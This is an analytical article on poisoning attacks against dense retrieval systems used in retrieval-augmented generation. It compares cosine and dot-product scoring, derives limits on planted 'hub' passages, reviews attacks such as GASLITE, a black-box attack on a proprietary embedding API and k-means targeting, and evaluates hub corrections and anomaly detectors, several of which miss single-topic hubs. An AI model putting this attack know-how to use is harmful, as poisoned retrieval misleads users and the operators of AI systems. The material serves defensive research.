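On Natural Questions, the success rate of each of the other 11 attacks differed by at most nine percentage points between the two scores. Most of these attacks target one known query at a time, and many copy it into the planted text, which gives the text's embedding a suitable direction without needing a large norm. Another attack, AgentPoison, optimises the trigger itself, so the questions and the planted text share the optimised words. It succeeded for 99% of queries under both scores.

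A norm filter also had little effect on these 11 attacks. When the benchmark tested it with cosine ranking on the same collection, their success changed by at most four points, so few of their texts seem to have had norms above the filter's threshold.

The choice of score mattered more when the planted texts had stronger competition. Zhang and colleagues made two larger versions of Natural Questions by adding texts that supported the correct answer and began with the target query. The table gives the average success rate of the 11 attacks, in per cent.

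| Correct texts added per query | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 26 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 |

In the original collection, most queries had only one correct text among the top five results, so a planted text that repeated the query could rank highly under either score. The added texts also repeated the query, so their embeddings pointed in similar directions to those of the planted texts, and differences in norm could then determine which ranked first.

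The largest change was in the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It combines the query with a filled-in template and does not need the retriever's weights. With five correct texts added, it succeeded for 13% of queries under cosine and 46% under the dot product. Shorter texts tend to have embeddings with larger norms in Contriever, so a short template could give the attack an unintended advantage under the dot product. The difference was much smaller for a variant that rewrites the template as ordinary factual prose, which succeeded for 47% of queries under cosine and 54% under the dot product.

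BadRAG and Phantom succeeded for at most 1% of queries on these larger collections under both scores. Adding good texts about the targeted queries therefore protected against both attacks even with the dot product, but an operator cannot do this for every possible query.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dot product is more vulnerable, particularly to white-box attacks. Their results fit the general claim, but the claim about white-box attacks depends heavily on BadRAG and Phantom. The other four white-box attacks gained an average of only one point from the dot product on the original Natural Questions, while three attacks that needed no access to the retriever's weights gained seven to nine points.

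### Passages built for a different score

The low cosine figures for BadRAG and Phantom may not show what an attacker could achieve against a cosine retriever. Zhang and colleagues say they reproduced both attacks faithfully, and they attribute the attacks' failure to limited robustness under cosine. The passages were therefore probably built for the dot product, Contriever's usual score, and then ranked by cosine. If so, the experiment tests whether the attacks transfer to cosine, as does the cosine ranking in the clipping experiment by Zhong and colleagues, and doesn't test an attacker who optimises for cosine. If Zhang and colleagues did rebuild BadRAG and Phantom for cosine, their results would be much stronger evidence in favour of using cosine.

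*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) concludes that its attack can succeed without knowledge of the retriever's scoring method. It attacks systems that retrieve image-text pairs by normalised dot product, and tests planted images optimised for either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. Optimising for cosine worked better, but the conclusion is plausible because a vector close to the query in Euclidean distance usually also points in a similar direction.

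Changing the score also does little against an attacker who can alter the retriever. *DisarmRAG* (2025) poisons the retriever so that it returns a planted instruction. The attack succeeded more than 85% of the time under both scores, and the instruction nearly always ranked first.

A defence that examines texts after retrieval may work equally well with cosine similarity and the dot product. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports nearly the same detection results for its system, RAGuard, with both. An operator could therefore switch to cosine similarity without losing this kind of protection.

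### What a passage's norm encodes

Switching to cosine reduces accuracy if the norms helped to identify relevant passages. Feng and Watanabe measured this signal with Cohen's d, the difference between the average norms of relevant and irrelevant documents, divided by their standard deviation. Relevant documents had clearly longer embeddings on benchmarks that require difficult reasoning, where Cohen's d averaged 1.22 and reached 1.80.

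On MS MARCO, by contrast, the relationship was weak or negative, so a longer vector does not always mean a more relevant passage. Feng and Watanabe hypothesize that norms may reflect how specific or detailed a document is, whereas the right passage in MS MARCO is often a short answer.

A larger norm does not reliably mean a longer text. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that Contriever-MS gives lower average scores as documents get longer. The retrievers in the study scored a single sentence containing the evidence higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. Contriever averages token vectors, so longer texts may have smaller norms, which could be part of the reason. But extra text can also turn the embedding away from the query, and normalisation would not correct that.

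Models can also prefer certain documents regardless of the query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) showed this for three large retrievers in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a document's embedding alone, whether annotators had marked it as relevant to some query. Documents that the classifier scored low were harder to find even when they were relevant. The retrievers tended to favour complete summaries of mainstream topics over niche or fragmentary documents.

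This preference need not depend on the norm. In a smaller experiment, Valentini and colleagues added a meaningless marker to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. After training, the retrievers were worse at retrieving documents without the marker. One of the models was a small version of E5, a family designed for cosine similarity, so this kind of preference can probably be encoded in an embedding's direction alone, in which case normalisation would not remove it. The study did not test any attacks, so it is unclear whether an attacker could exploit such a preference.

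### Switching a model after training

An operator can normalise an existing index in minutes, but this discards norms that the model may have learned to rely on. In the clipping experiment, ranking by cosine lowered Contriever's accuracy by about seven points. Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned a Contriever model with a method that kept the passages' norms. Its nDCG@10 was 33.4 with dot-product ranking and 27.3 with cosine ranking, a relative loss of 18%.

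Switching to cosine similarity does not always cause this loss. When the same researchers trained a retriever from Qwen3, a general language model, it failed to learn useful passage norms. Including the norms at search time made its results worse, so a model like this would benefit from cosine ranking.

Switching from cosine to the dot product can also hurt retrieval. Feng and Watanabe removed E5's final normalisation step and fine-tuned the model with the dot product. It scored 16.7 on MS MARCO, compared with 33.6 for a version fine-tuned with cosine. With six times as much training data, the gap narrowed, with scores of 24.9 and 33.9.

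Before switching, an operator can compare the norms of relevant and irrelevant passages for a sample of queries. In Feng and Watanabe's experiments, a larger difference was correlated with a larger benefit from training that preserved passage norms, at 0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for RetroMAE, another retrieval model based on BERT. These correlations are too weak for the comparison to replace a direct accuracy test, but it can indicate which models could lose the most accuracy.

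### Training with cosine from the start

A model trained for cosine can learn to put all the information it needs into the direction of its embeddings. Feng and Watanabe compared cosine and dot-product training on the same models and data. They also tested a third version that normalises passages but not queries. It ranks passages exactly as cosine does at search time, but the query's norm still affects training.

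The table gives nDCG@10 for the three versions, each using its own score to rank documents. BEIR covers 14 varied search tasks, BRIGHT covers 12 that require reasoning, and the multi-hop tests need facts from several documents.

| Starting model | Test | Cosine | Dot product | Only passages normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | MS MARCO | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| Contriever | BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 42.5 |
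| Contriever | BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| Contriever | Multi-hop | 51.4 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| RetroMAE | MS MARCO | 30.7 | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| RetroMAE | BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| RetroMAE | BRIGHT | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| RetroMAE | Multi-hop | 50.7 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 | MS MARCO | 31.3 | 13.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3 | BEIR | 44.8 | 13.4 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 | BRIGHT | 11.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | Multi-hop | 54.6 | 16.8 | 57.6 |

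For RetroMAE and Qwen3, normalising only the passages gave better results than the dot product on every test, so an operator training these models would not gain accuracy by keeping passage norms in the ranking. For Contriever, the dot product still did better outside MS MARCO, but normalising only the passages recovered much of the accuracy that cosine training lost. The Qwen3 results come from a single training run, while the others are averages of three.

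Cosine's weak results on Contriever are partly due to the scale used in training. The loss multiplies each similarity by this fixed scale, the inverse of the temperature, and the main experiments set it to 20 because cosine did best on MS MARCO-style queries at that value. In a separate comparison at a scale of 40, cosine's gap behind the dot product shrank from 7.6 points at a scale of 20 to 0.3 on the multi-hop tests, from 3.1 to 0.7 on BEIR, and from 5.5 to 2.7 on BRIGHT. The larger scale lowered cosine's score on the MS MARCO-style queries by only half a point.

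At this larger scale, ordinary cosine also did about as well as normalising only the passages. This makes sense because the norm of an unnormalised query acts as an extra scale during training. For comparison, E5 and GTR-T5 train with a scale of 100. A Contriever model trained with cosine and a suitable scale can therefore perform almost as well as one trained with the dot product on many tasks, though it still does worse on tasks that require reasoning.

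Feng and Watanabe also tested the scores in a complete system, in which the language model Flan-T5-Large answered questions after reading five passages retrieved by Contriever. With cosine training at a scale of 20, the system answered 23.0% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 24.5% for the dot product. The gap was wider on HotpotQA, at 27.2% compared with 32.9%. Normalising only the passages gave 22.8% on Natural Questions and 31.5% on HotpotQA. This recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost on HotpotQA while still ranking passages by direction alone.

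## Poisoning through direction alone

Under cosine similarity, an attacker gains nothing by lengthening a passage's embedding but can still choose its direction. The best direction is close to that of the targeted queries' centroid, where the passage can become a hub, a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. Such attacks have ranked first for every known query tested. With ten passages, they have reached the top ten for more than 70% of unseen queries on one subject. They do much worse against general traffic because no single direction is close to many unrelated queries.

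### The limit on average similarity

Take n queries whose embeddings have length 1, and a passage p that also has length 1. The passage's average cosine with the queries is m · p, where m is the queries' centroid. This can't exceed ||m||, and it equals ||m|| when p points in exactly the same direction as m. The centroid's norm depends on how similar the queries are to one another:

||m||² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · qⱼ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) c

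Here c is the average cosine between two different queries. The n terms that compare a query with itself each equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) terms average c. The highest possible average cosine is therefore

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) c), or about √c when n is large

| Average cosine between queries (c) | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries | Very many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
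| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

No search method can beat these figures, and real passages may fall short of them because there may be no text whose embedding points in exactly the right direction.

The attacker only needs the passage to outscore the one ranked k-th for each query, not to have a high average score. The passage can therefore do badly on some queries to win others, but the same formula applies to the group it wins. For a passage to have a cosine of at least t with every query in a large group, the group's average pairwise cosine must be at least about t², which is 0.36 for t = 0.6. If the queries are all perpendicular, a passage can have a cosine of 0.6 with at most two of them.

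### Why narrow subjects are easier targets

Queries about Harry Potter share a name and a subject, so their embeddings tend to be similar and c is high. General traffic mixes questions about mortgages, vaccines and flowers, so c is lower, and so is the best average similarity a passage can reach. Consistent with this, GASLITE's success on the five cosine retrievers fell sharply when the target widened from single subjects to general queries. On most of the nine models that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked, a single passage aimed at general queries did not reach the top ten for any of them.

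A narrow subject also requires fewer sample queries. The attacker aims at the centroid of a sample, which differs somewhat from the centroid of all the queries that users will send. A vector placed exactly in the direction of the sample's centroid has an average cosine with unseen queries of roughly

c / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) c)

With 60 sample queries and c = 0.4, this is 0.625, almost the limit of 0.632. With c = 0.04 it is 0.17, about 15% below the limit of 0.20.

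An attacker with several passages can divide a broad target into narrow ones. Suppose general traffic consists of ten equally common subjects, with an average cosine of 0.5 between queries on the same subject and 0 between queries on different subjects. A single passage can have an average cosine of at most about 0.22 with all the queries. If the attacker instead uses ten passages, one for each subject, each can average 0.71 with the queries on its own subject.

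K-means suits the attack because, for queries of length 1, minimising its objective is the same as maximising the average of the squared limits ||m||², weighted by group size. The squared distances between n such queries and their centroid m add up to n(1 − ||m||²), and the objective is the total of these distances over all groups.

Passages made for a broad target can also work on narrower ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised GASLITE passages on varied MS MARCO queries and planted them in other collections. The passages did notably better on collections devoted to one field, such as FiQA's financial questions and SciFact's scientific claims. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that optimising on varied queries helps produce passages that also work on narrower sets. Collection size could also explain the result, because a planted passage has far fewer competitors in SciFact (about 5,200 passages) or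 FiQA (about 58,000) than in MS MARCO (8.8 million).

### Attacks on one known query

When the target is a single query, a planted passage's cosine with it can be at most 1. GASLITE's passages came close enough to that limit to rank first for all 50 known queries on the five cosine retrievers, even though each passage opened with an unrelated hostile message. The table gives average cosines with the query and then the percentage of queries for which two simpler methods took first place.

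| Retriever | Cosine, message alone | Cosine, query pasted in | Cosine, GASLITE | First place, query pasted in | First place, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.881 | 0.971 | 27 | 33 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.618 | 0.974 | 10 | 100 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.785 | 0.957 | 29 | 10 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.635 | 0.832 | 84 | 100 |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 0.001 | 0.601 | 0.955 | 6 | 94 |

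A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. Genuine answers are rarely this close to a query, because an answer has to contain information that the query lacks. For an E5 query about how to respond when parents bring a baby home, the planted passage had a cosine of 0.970 with the query, and the best genuine passage had 0.859.

If an operator flagged passages that match a query this closely, the attacker could stop the search earlier, once the passage outscores the genuine ones. The rule would also flag legitimate pages that repeat a common question.

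A poisoned passage can have almost the same cosine with a known query in E5 (0.971) as in MiniLM (0.974). Yet a single passage reached 43% of unseen queries on a subject with E5 and only 12% with MiniLM. The attacker can evidently find text whose embedding points in a chosen direction in either model, so the difference on whole subjects more likely comes from how each model arranges its queries and genuine passages.

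### Attacks on one subject, with and without the weights

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested E5 on a subject with strong commercial competition. They invented a phone brand that appeared nowhere in MS MARCO, then added 200 passages promoting real brands, some written as direct answers to buyers' questions. Ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten, but ten passages with optimised words added did so for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. The iPhone, which had related terms in about 115,000 passages, appeared for 75% of the same questions, down from 77.5% before the attack. Ordinary competition for a subject therefore doesn't necessarily keep a planted hub out of the results.

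All these attacks used the retriever's weights. In *TROPT*, a paper about software for this kind of text search, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are private. Customers can use the model only through an online interface that returns a vector for each text they submit. The attack made random changes to a passage and used the returned vectors to find changes that brought it closer to the centroid of the sample queries. For comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif used GASLITE to attack E5 with full access to E5's weights.

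In both tests, Ben-Tov and Sharif planted ten passages in MS MARCO. They used 61 queries about Harry Potter to build the passages and another 62 to measure success. The passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the unseen queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the result on OpenAI's model as the best so far for an attack on a proprietary embedding model using only the model's output.

The test covers only one subject, Harry Potter, which was fairly easy in the earlier attack on Qwen3. It still suggests that keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to stop an attacker who can submit texts to the model and read the resulting vectors. Such an attacker doesn't need to reuse passages made for another model, which rarely work. When *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* planted passages made for each of eight retrievers in the collections of the other seven, success stayed below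 1% in every case. A model offers more protection if outsiders cannot obtain its embeddings or don't know which model the operator uses.

*TROPT* also compares 14 search methods on four cosine retrievers, each with a fixed computing budget. Methods that got closer to the centroid tended to reach more queries, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two rankings on unseen queries. This supports using the centroid as the attack's target. Three methods from research on jailbreaking language models ranked ahead of GASLITE on average, so attackers can probably achieve higher success rates under cosine than those published for GASLITE.

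### Crowded embedding spaces

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that cosine retrievers differ in vulnerability partly because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's embeddings to crowd into a narrow range of directions. Vectors with random directions in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. The average cosine between the hostile messages and the unrelated queries is close to this in MiniLM, at 0.016, but is 0.685 in E5. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that queries spread over a wider range of directions need more planted passages to cover them. They present this as a hypothesis and leave testing whether the link is causal to later work.

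The limit of √c seems to support them strongly, because unrelated queries are more similar to one another in a crowded space, so a hub can score higher, but the genuine passages score higher too.

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose every query and every genuine passage has a component of size a along one common direction, and the rest of its embedding is specific to that text. If r is the cosine between the specific parts of a query and a genuine passage, their overall cosine is

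a² + (1 − a²) r

Unrelated queries have an r of about 0, so c = a². A planted passage that points exactly along the common direction has a cosine of a, or √c, with every query. It outranks a genuine passage if

r < a / (1 + a)

| Passage | Cosine with the query, c = 0.04 | Cosine with the query, c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hub | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Genuine, unrelated (r = 0) | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Genuine, loosely related (r = 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.79 |
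| Genuine, closely related (r = 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The hub's score is more than four times as high in the crowded space, but a closely related passage still scores higher. Crowding helps the attacker in this model because the hub outranks genuine passages with an r of up to 0.46, compared with 0.17 in the other space. Whether the hub enters the top k depends on how good the k-th genuine result is.

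In two of Ben-Tov and Sharif's worked examples, the best genuine passages scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on E5. If unrelated texts score about 0.7, these passages have an r of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so a hub for all queries would rank below them. A hub for one subject can score higher because it can also match what the queries on that subject have in common.

In such a compressed range, small differences in direction can greatly change an attack's success. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their full search with weaker versions on E5, using one passage aimed at Harry Potter queries. The full version's passage had a cosine of 0.975 to the centroid and reached the top ten for 85% of the queries used to build it. A passage with a cosine of 0.966 reached the top ten for 71% of them, and one with 0.822 for only 7%. A defender should therefore judge an attack by its success rate rather than its cosine.

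Arctic does not fit a simple link between crowding and vulnerability. Ranked by the cosine between the messages and the unrelated queries, the five cosine retrievers are E5, GTR-T5, Arctic, MiniLM and MPNet. Ranking them by the success of a single passage on one subject gives the same order, except that Arctic moves from third to first. The rank correlation is 0.7, but with only five models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

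One possible reason is that Arctic adds a fixed instruction to queries but not to passages. This could move the queries' embeddings closer together without moving those of genuine passages. The limit on a hub's score depends on how similar the queries are to one another, so it could be high even though queries and ordinary passages have low cosines. In the simple model with c = 0.7, a genuine passage with no component along the queries' common direction could score at most 0.55, well below the hub's 0.84. Arctic's other results fit this explanation. Passages with the query pasted in ranked first for 84% of known queries, although their average cosine was only 0.635. But nobody appears to have tested the instruction's effect on poisoning.

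### The correlation across seven retrievers

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* provides a second test of the link between crowding and attack success. It measures crowding as the average cosine similarity over 100,000 random pairs of passage embeddings and compares this with HotFlip's success on seven cosine retrievers. It leaves out Contriever because norm inflation would distort the comparison. On MS MARCO, the correlation was 0.91 (p < 0.01).

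With only seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.99. With 50 planted passages, HotFlip succeeded for 6% to 10% of queries on BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and for less than 1% on the other four models. The correlation therefore depends mostly on how those three models differ from the rest.

Low accuracy is another possible explanation besides crowding. Models that were less accurate on MS MARCO tended to be easier to poison, with a correlation of −0.67 between nDCG@10 and attack success, calculated from the paper's figures. A less accurate model may give genuine answers lower scores, which makes them easier to displace. Crowding may also partly reflect a more general weakness in these models, because on MS MARCO it was strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.97) with the damage done by misspelled, reordered and synonym-swapped queries.

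The evidence from other datasets is weaker. The significant correlations that the paper discusses for Natural Questions and HotpotQA concern altered queries, not poisoning. Attack success rates on HotpotQA and MS MARCO also have a correlation of only about 0.33 across the seven models. On Linq, for example, HotFlip succeeded for 44% of HotpotQA queries but less than 1% of MS MARCO queries. If each model is about equally crowded on both collections, crowding can't predict both sets of results well.

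IsoScore, a different measure of anisotropy, suggests the opposite, if anything. It measures how evenly a model's embeddings vary across the available dimensions. More even variation was correlated with higher attack success on Natural Questions (0.65) and HotpotQA (0.62), but only weakly on MS MARCO (0.14). None of these correlations was statistically significant. An operator who wants to use crowding as a warning sign should therefore measure the average cosine, preferably between queries as well as passages, and still test the model with an actual attack.

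### Training a model to be less crowded

If crowding makes a retriever easier to poison, training could in principle reduce the problem. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes fine-tuning the smallest version of Qwen3-Embedding on MS MARCO with a penalty on the average cosine between documents. On FiQA, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139. Retrieval accuracy, measured by nDCG@10, was 35.5 with and without the penalty.

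The less crowded model was not consistently more robust to altered queries, such as misspellings and paraphrases. The paper concludes that the average cosine is more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target. However, the experiment did not include a poisoning attack, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would make a model harder to poison.

The simple model above suggests that the penalty could affect the two kinds of robustness differently. If it only shrinks the component that all embeddings share, it doesn't change r for any query and genuine passage, or the order of the genuine results. Accuracy would then stay the same, as it did in the experiment, and a misspelled query would do as much harm as before. A planted hub would lose part of its advantage because it relies on the shared component. If queries were as crowded as documents, the fall from 0.801 to 0.139 would lower the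 highest r that a hub can beat from 0.47 to 0.27.

A real model may behave less simply, since fine-tuning can change more than the shared component. Queries on one subject would also remain similar to one another, because retrieval by subject depends on that similarity. Reducing crowding is therefore more likely to help against broad attacks than against attacks on a single subject. Running a poisoning attack on the two versions of Qwen3-Embedding would test this directly, because they are about equally accurate but differ greatly in crowding.

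### ColBERT and other models with many vectors

ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, scales each of these vectors to length 1, so norm inflation cannot help an attacker. A passage's score is the sum of the best matches for the query's token vectors:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, pⱼ)

The limit of √c applies to a single vector, and a ColBERT passage has many. Suppose a query has two token vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A passage with one vector halfway between them scores about 0.71 for each token, or 1.41 in total. A passage with two vectors, one matching each token, gets the full score of 2. A planted passage can therefore carry separate vectors for different words that users might type, rather than a single vector that has to suit them all.

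This may be why the attack by Zhong and colleagues succeeded more often on ColBERT with 250-token passages (20.1%) than with 50-token ones (11.5%), whereas on Contriever-MS its success rate stopped rising at 20 tokens. More tokens give a ColBERT passage more chances to match a query, much as a larger norm raises a passage's score under the dot product. Genuine passages also gain from extra tokens, but their words aren't optimized to match as many queries as possible.

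An operator can limit this advantage by splitting long documents into short passages before indexing them. An attacker could respond by planting more passages, but that would make the attack more conspicuous.

ColBERT's score also makes the attack slower to compute. The best-matching passage token can differ from query to query, so the attacker can't average the queries in advance and has to score each candidate passage against every query.

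The 20.1% success rate is much lower than the rates on Contriever in the same study, but that study used HotFlip and questions on every subject. GASLITE's published tests cover only retrievers with one vector per text, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* leaves models with many vectors to future work. It is therefore unknown how well ColBERT would resist a stronger search aimed at a single subject.

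## Scores calibrated against reference queries and passages

Hubs can be detected because they score well against unrelated queries. An operator can measure this with a bank of reference queries and lower the score of any passage that ranks highly against all of them. In the one direct test against deliberate attacks, which used images and captions, such a correction removed general-purpose hubs from first place but barely affected hubs built for a single topic. Other defences use clean data to set an alarm threshold. They catch many known attacks but also raise false alarms, and their developers often don't measure how many.

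### A simple correction

Let s(q, p) be the raw score of passage p for query q. The operator scores p against every query in the bank, then computes the mean μ_p and the standard deviation σ_p of those scores. The corrected score is

z(q, p) = (s(q, p) − μ_p) / σ_p

The calibrated score measures how much better a passage suits this query than it suits queries in general. Suppose a user asks a question about Harry Potter and the reference bank holds thousands of general queries. The figures below are invented. They assume a cosine retriever whose queries have an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, so no passage can have an average cosine above about 0.60 with all of them.

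| Passage | Raw score | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted for Harry Potter queries | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 5.25 |
| Planted for all queries | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Best genuine answer | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 3.63 |
| Second genuine answer | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 3.00 |

The passage planted for all queries falls from second place to last. The passage planted for Harry Potter queries stays first because its mean score over general queries is typical of a genuine passage. If one reference query in a thousand were about Harry Potter, that mean would rise by only about 0.0004.

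A bank of Harry Potter questions would expose the second attack. If the planted passage averages 0.79 over them with a standard deviation of 0.03, its corrected score drops to 0.33. A genuine answer that averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08 gets 2.00. But the operator would need a bank for every topic an attacker might target, and the correction would also penalize a good general article about the series, which is relevant to most of the questions.

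With a dot product, the correction also removes the advantage of length. If m is the centroid of the reference queries and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, then

z(q, p) = (q − m) · p / √(pᵀCp)

Doubling the length of p doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the corrected score, so the score doesn't change. The correction also takes little compute, because the operator divides each stored vector by its σ_p, subtracts m from each incoming query, and searches an ordinary inner-product index.

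Every passage now has an average corrected score of zero over the bank, so an attacker can no longer gain by raising the average over general queries. An attacker with a topic in mind still can. If the topic's queries have centroid t, the best average corrected score that any vector can reach on them is

√((t − m)ᵀC⁻¹(t − m))

This is large whenever the topic stands well apart from general traffic, as most topics do.

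### Established hub corrections

Researchers devised similar corrections for hubs that arise without an attacker, originally to translate words by matching the embeddings of two languages. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) compares a passage only with its nearest reference queries:

CSLS(q, p) = 2 cos(q, p) − r(q) − r(p)

Here r(p) is the average cosine between p and the K reference queries closest to it, and r(q) is the average cosine between q and its K closest passages. For a given query, r(q) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

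CSLS needs only about K reference queries on a topic to detect a hub there, however large the rest of the bank is. With K = 10 and ten Harry Potter questions in the bank, the planted passage in the example scores 2 × 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.81, slightly below the best genuine answer at 2 × 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.82. With no such questions in the bank, the planted passage would still score higher than the genuine answer.

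The inverted softmax divides a passage's score for the current query by its total over the bank, after an exponential that exaggerates the differences:

exp(β s(q, p)) / Σ_b exp(β s(b, p))

The sum runs over the reference queries b. A larger β gives more weight to the queries that match the passage best, so a small group of queries on one topic can also affect the correction. Under a dot product, the correction doesn't exactly cancel the effect of the passage vector's length. If the vector is very long, the largest term dominates the sum, and extra length raises the corrected score only if the current query matches the passage better than every reference query does.

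### The test on images and captions

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) tested querybank normalisation, a correction of this kind, against deliberate hubs. This method applies the inverted softmax only when a query's top result is an item that also ranked highly for some reference query. The main experiment used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection, with ImageBind, which embeds text and images in the same space.

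The attacker moves a photograph's embedding towards the centroid of the target captions by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. For a universal hub, the target was a random sample of 100 captions. For a concept-specific hub, it was either all the captions containing a chosen word or one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the hub ranked first or in the top ten, before and after the correction.

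| Hub | Queries tested | First, before | First, after | Top ten, before | Top ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| One word | Containing the word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| One cluster | In the cluster | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| One cluster | Unrelated | 8.6 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 7.6 |

The correction lowered the universal hub's median rank from first to about 700th. Without an attack, it slightly improved accuracy, with the right photograph in first place for 49.9% of captions instead of 48.4%.

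The correction did little against the concept-specific hubs because, as in the worked example, the reference queries did not resemble the targeted ones. It may even have helped the attacker. After the correction, a cluster hub still reached nearly all its targets but almost never ranked first for anyone else, so fewer users would see an irrelevant result and report it.

None of these hubs was built to evade the correction, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues expect an attacker who knows about it to do better. They also gave the defence an advantage by recomputing the reference scores after adding each hub, which they consider too much computation for a large, constantly changing collection. If the operator recomputes only occasionally, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. A variant of the defence that runs over 100 times faster let the universal hub into the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

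The universal hubs were also unusually strong because of a gap between text and images. A photograph's average cosine with its own captions was only 0.311, while the hub's average with all captions was 0.392. When the queries were images, hubs ranked first for 4% to 20% of them, depending on the model. Text search is probably closer to this image-query case, because a genuine passage can score well above any vector that has to suit every query. The correction would therefore mostly stop universal hubs in a text collection, where they already tend to fail, and would do little about attacks on one subject.

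There is no known test of these corrections on a deliberately poisoned text collection. The closest work is *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector from Cisco. The detector counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results for 10,000 sampled queries and flags items whose counts are far above the median. It also looks for other signs, such as an item being retrieved for many unrelated subjects, but it doesn't correct similarity scores. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts from FiQA, the five planted hubs received the five highest suspicion scores.

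Single-topic hubs were again harder to find. In a test with ten single-topic hubs and 15 harmless universal hubs, none of the single-topic hubs ranked among the ten most suspicious items. All of them did when Habler and colleagues sampled queries only from the targeted topic, which requires knowing that topic in advance.

To estimate false alarms, the researchers scanned a million clean MS MARCO passages. Reviewing the top-scoring 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 harmless passages. However, none of the clean passages scored above 10, while the hubs planted in other collections scored 13 to 17. The hubs in these tests were vectors optimised directly, and an attacker limited to real words might produce weaker ones that stand out less. The tests also did not include an attacker trying to avoid detection.

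### Distance from clean documents

Xian and colleagues, whose medical attack puts the expected question in front of the attacker's text, propose a detector that needs no queries at search time. The operator collects clean documents related to the questions worth protecting and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix S of their embeddings. A new document with embedding x gets the score

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ = (1 − β)S + β (tr(S)/d) I

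This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean documents vary little. A planted document can therefore have an ordinary norm and still look abnormal. The second term in Σ, in which d is the number of dimensions, tr(S) the total variance and I the identity matrix, keeps the calculation stable when there are few clean documents. Increasing β makes the weighting more equal across directions. In their tests, detection fell from 99% at β = 0.001 to between 95% and 98% at β = 0.2.

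With the retrievers MedCPT and SPECTER, the detector caught over 98% of the planted documents, while a plain norm test missed most of them. With Contriever, the detector did only about as well as the norm test.

The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores, so about 5% of them exceed it. At that rate, the detector would flag about 100,000 of the two million PubMed documents sampled in the study. The true rate could well be higher, because the covariance and the threshold both come from the same documents, and new documents usually lie further from a fitted distribution than the ones used to fit it.

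This error can be large in a related detector, DRS, which looks for shifts in directions where clean documents hardly vary. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, compared ten defences, including DRS, on four collections. DRS's threshold should have flagged 1% of clean documents but flagged about 10% on average, and DRS still missed between 70% and 93% of the planted ones. An earlier version of their test fitted DRS to 199 clean documents, fewer than the 384 dimensions of the embeddings, and DRS then blocked between 52% and 99% of clean text. Kumar and Sahaym did not test the detector from the medical study, whose second term in Σ guards against this failure.

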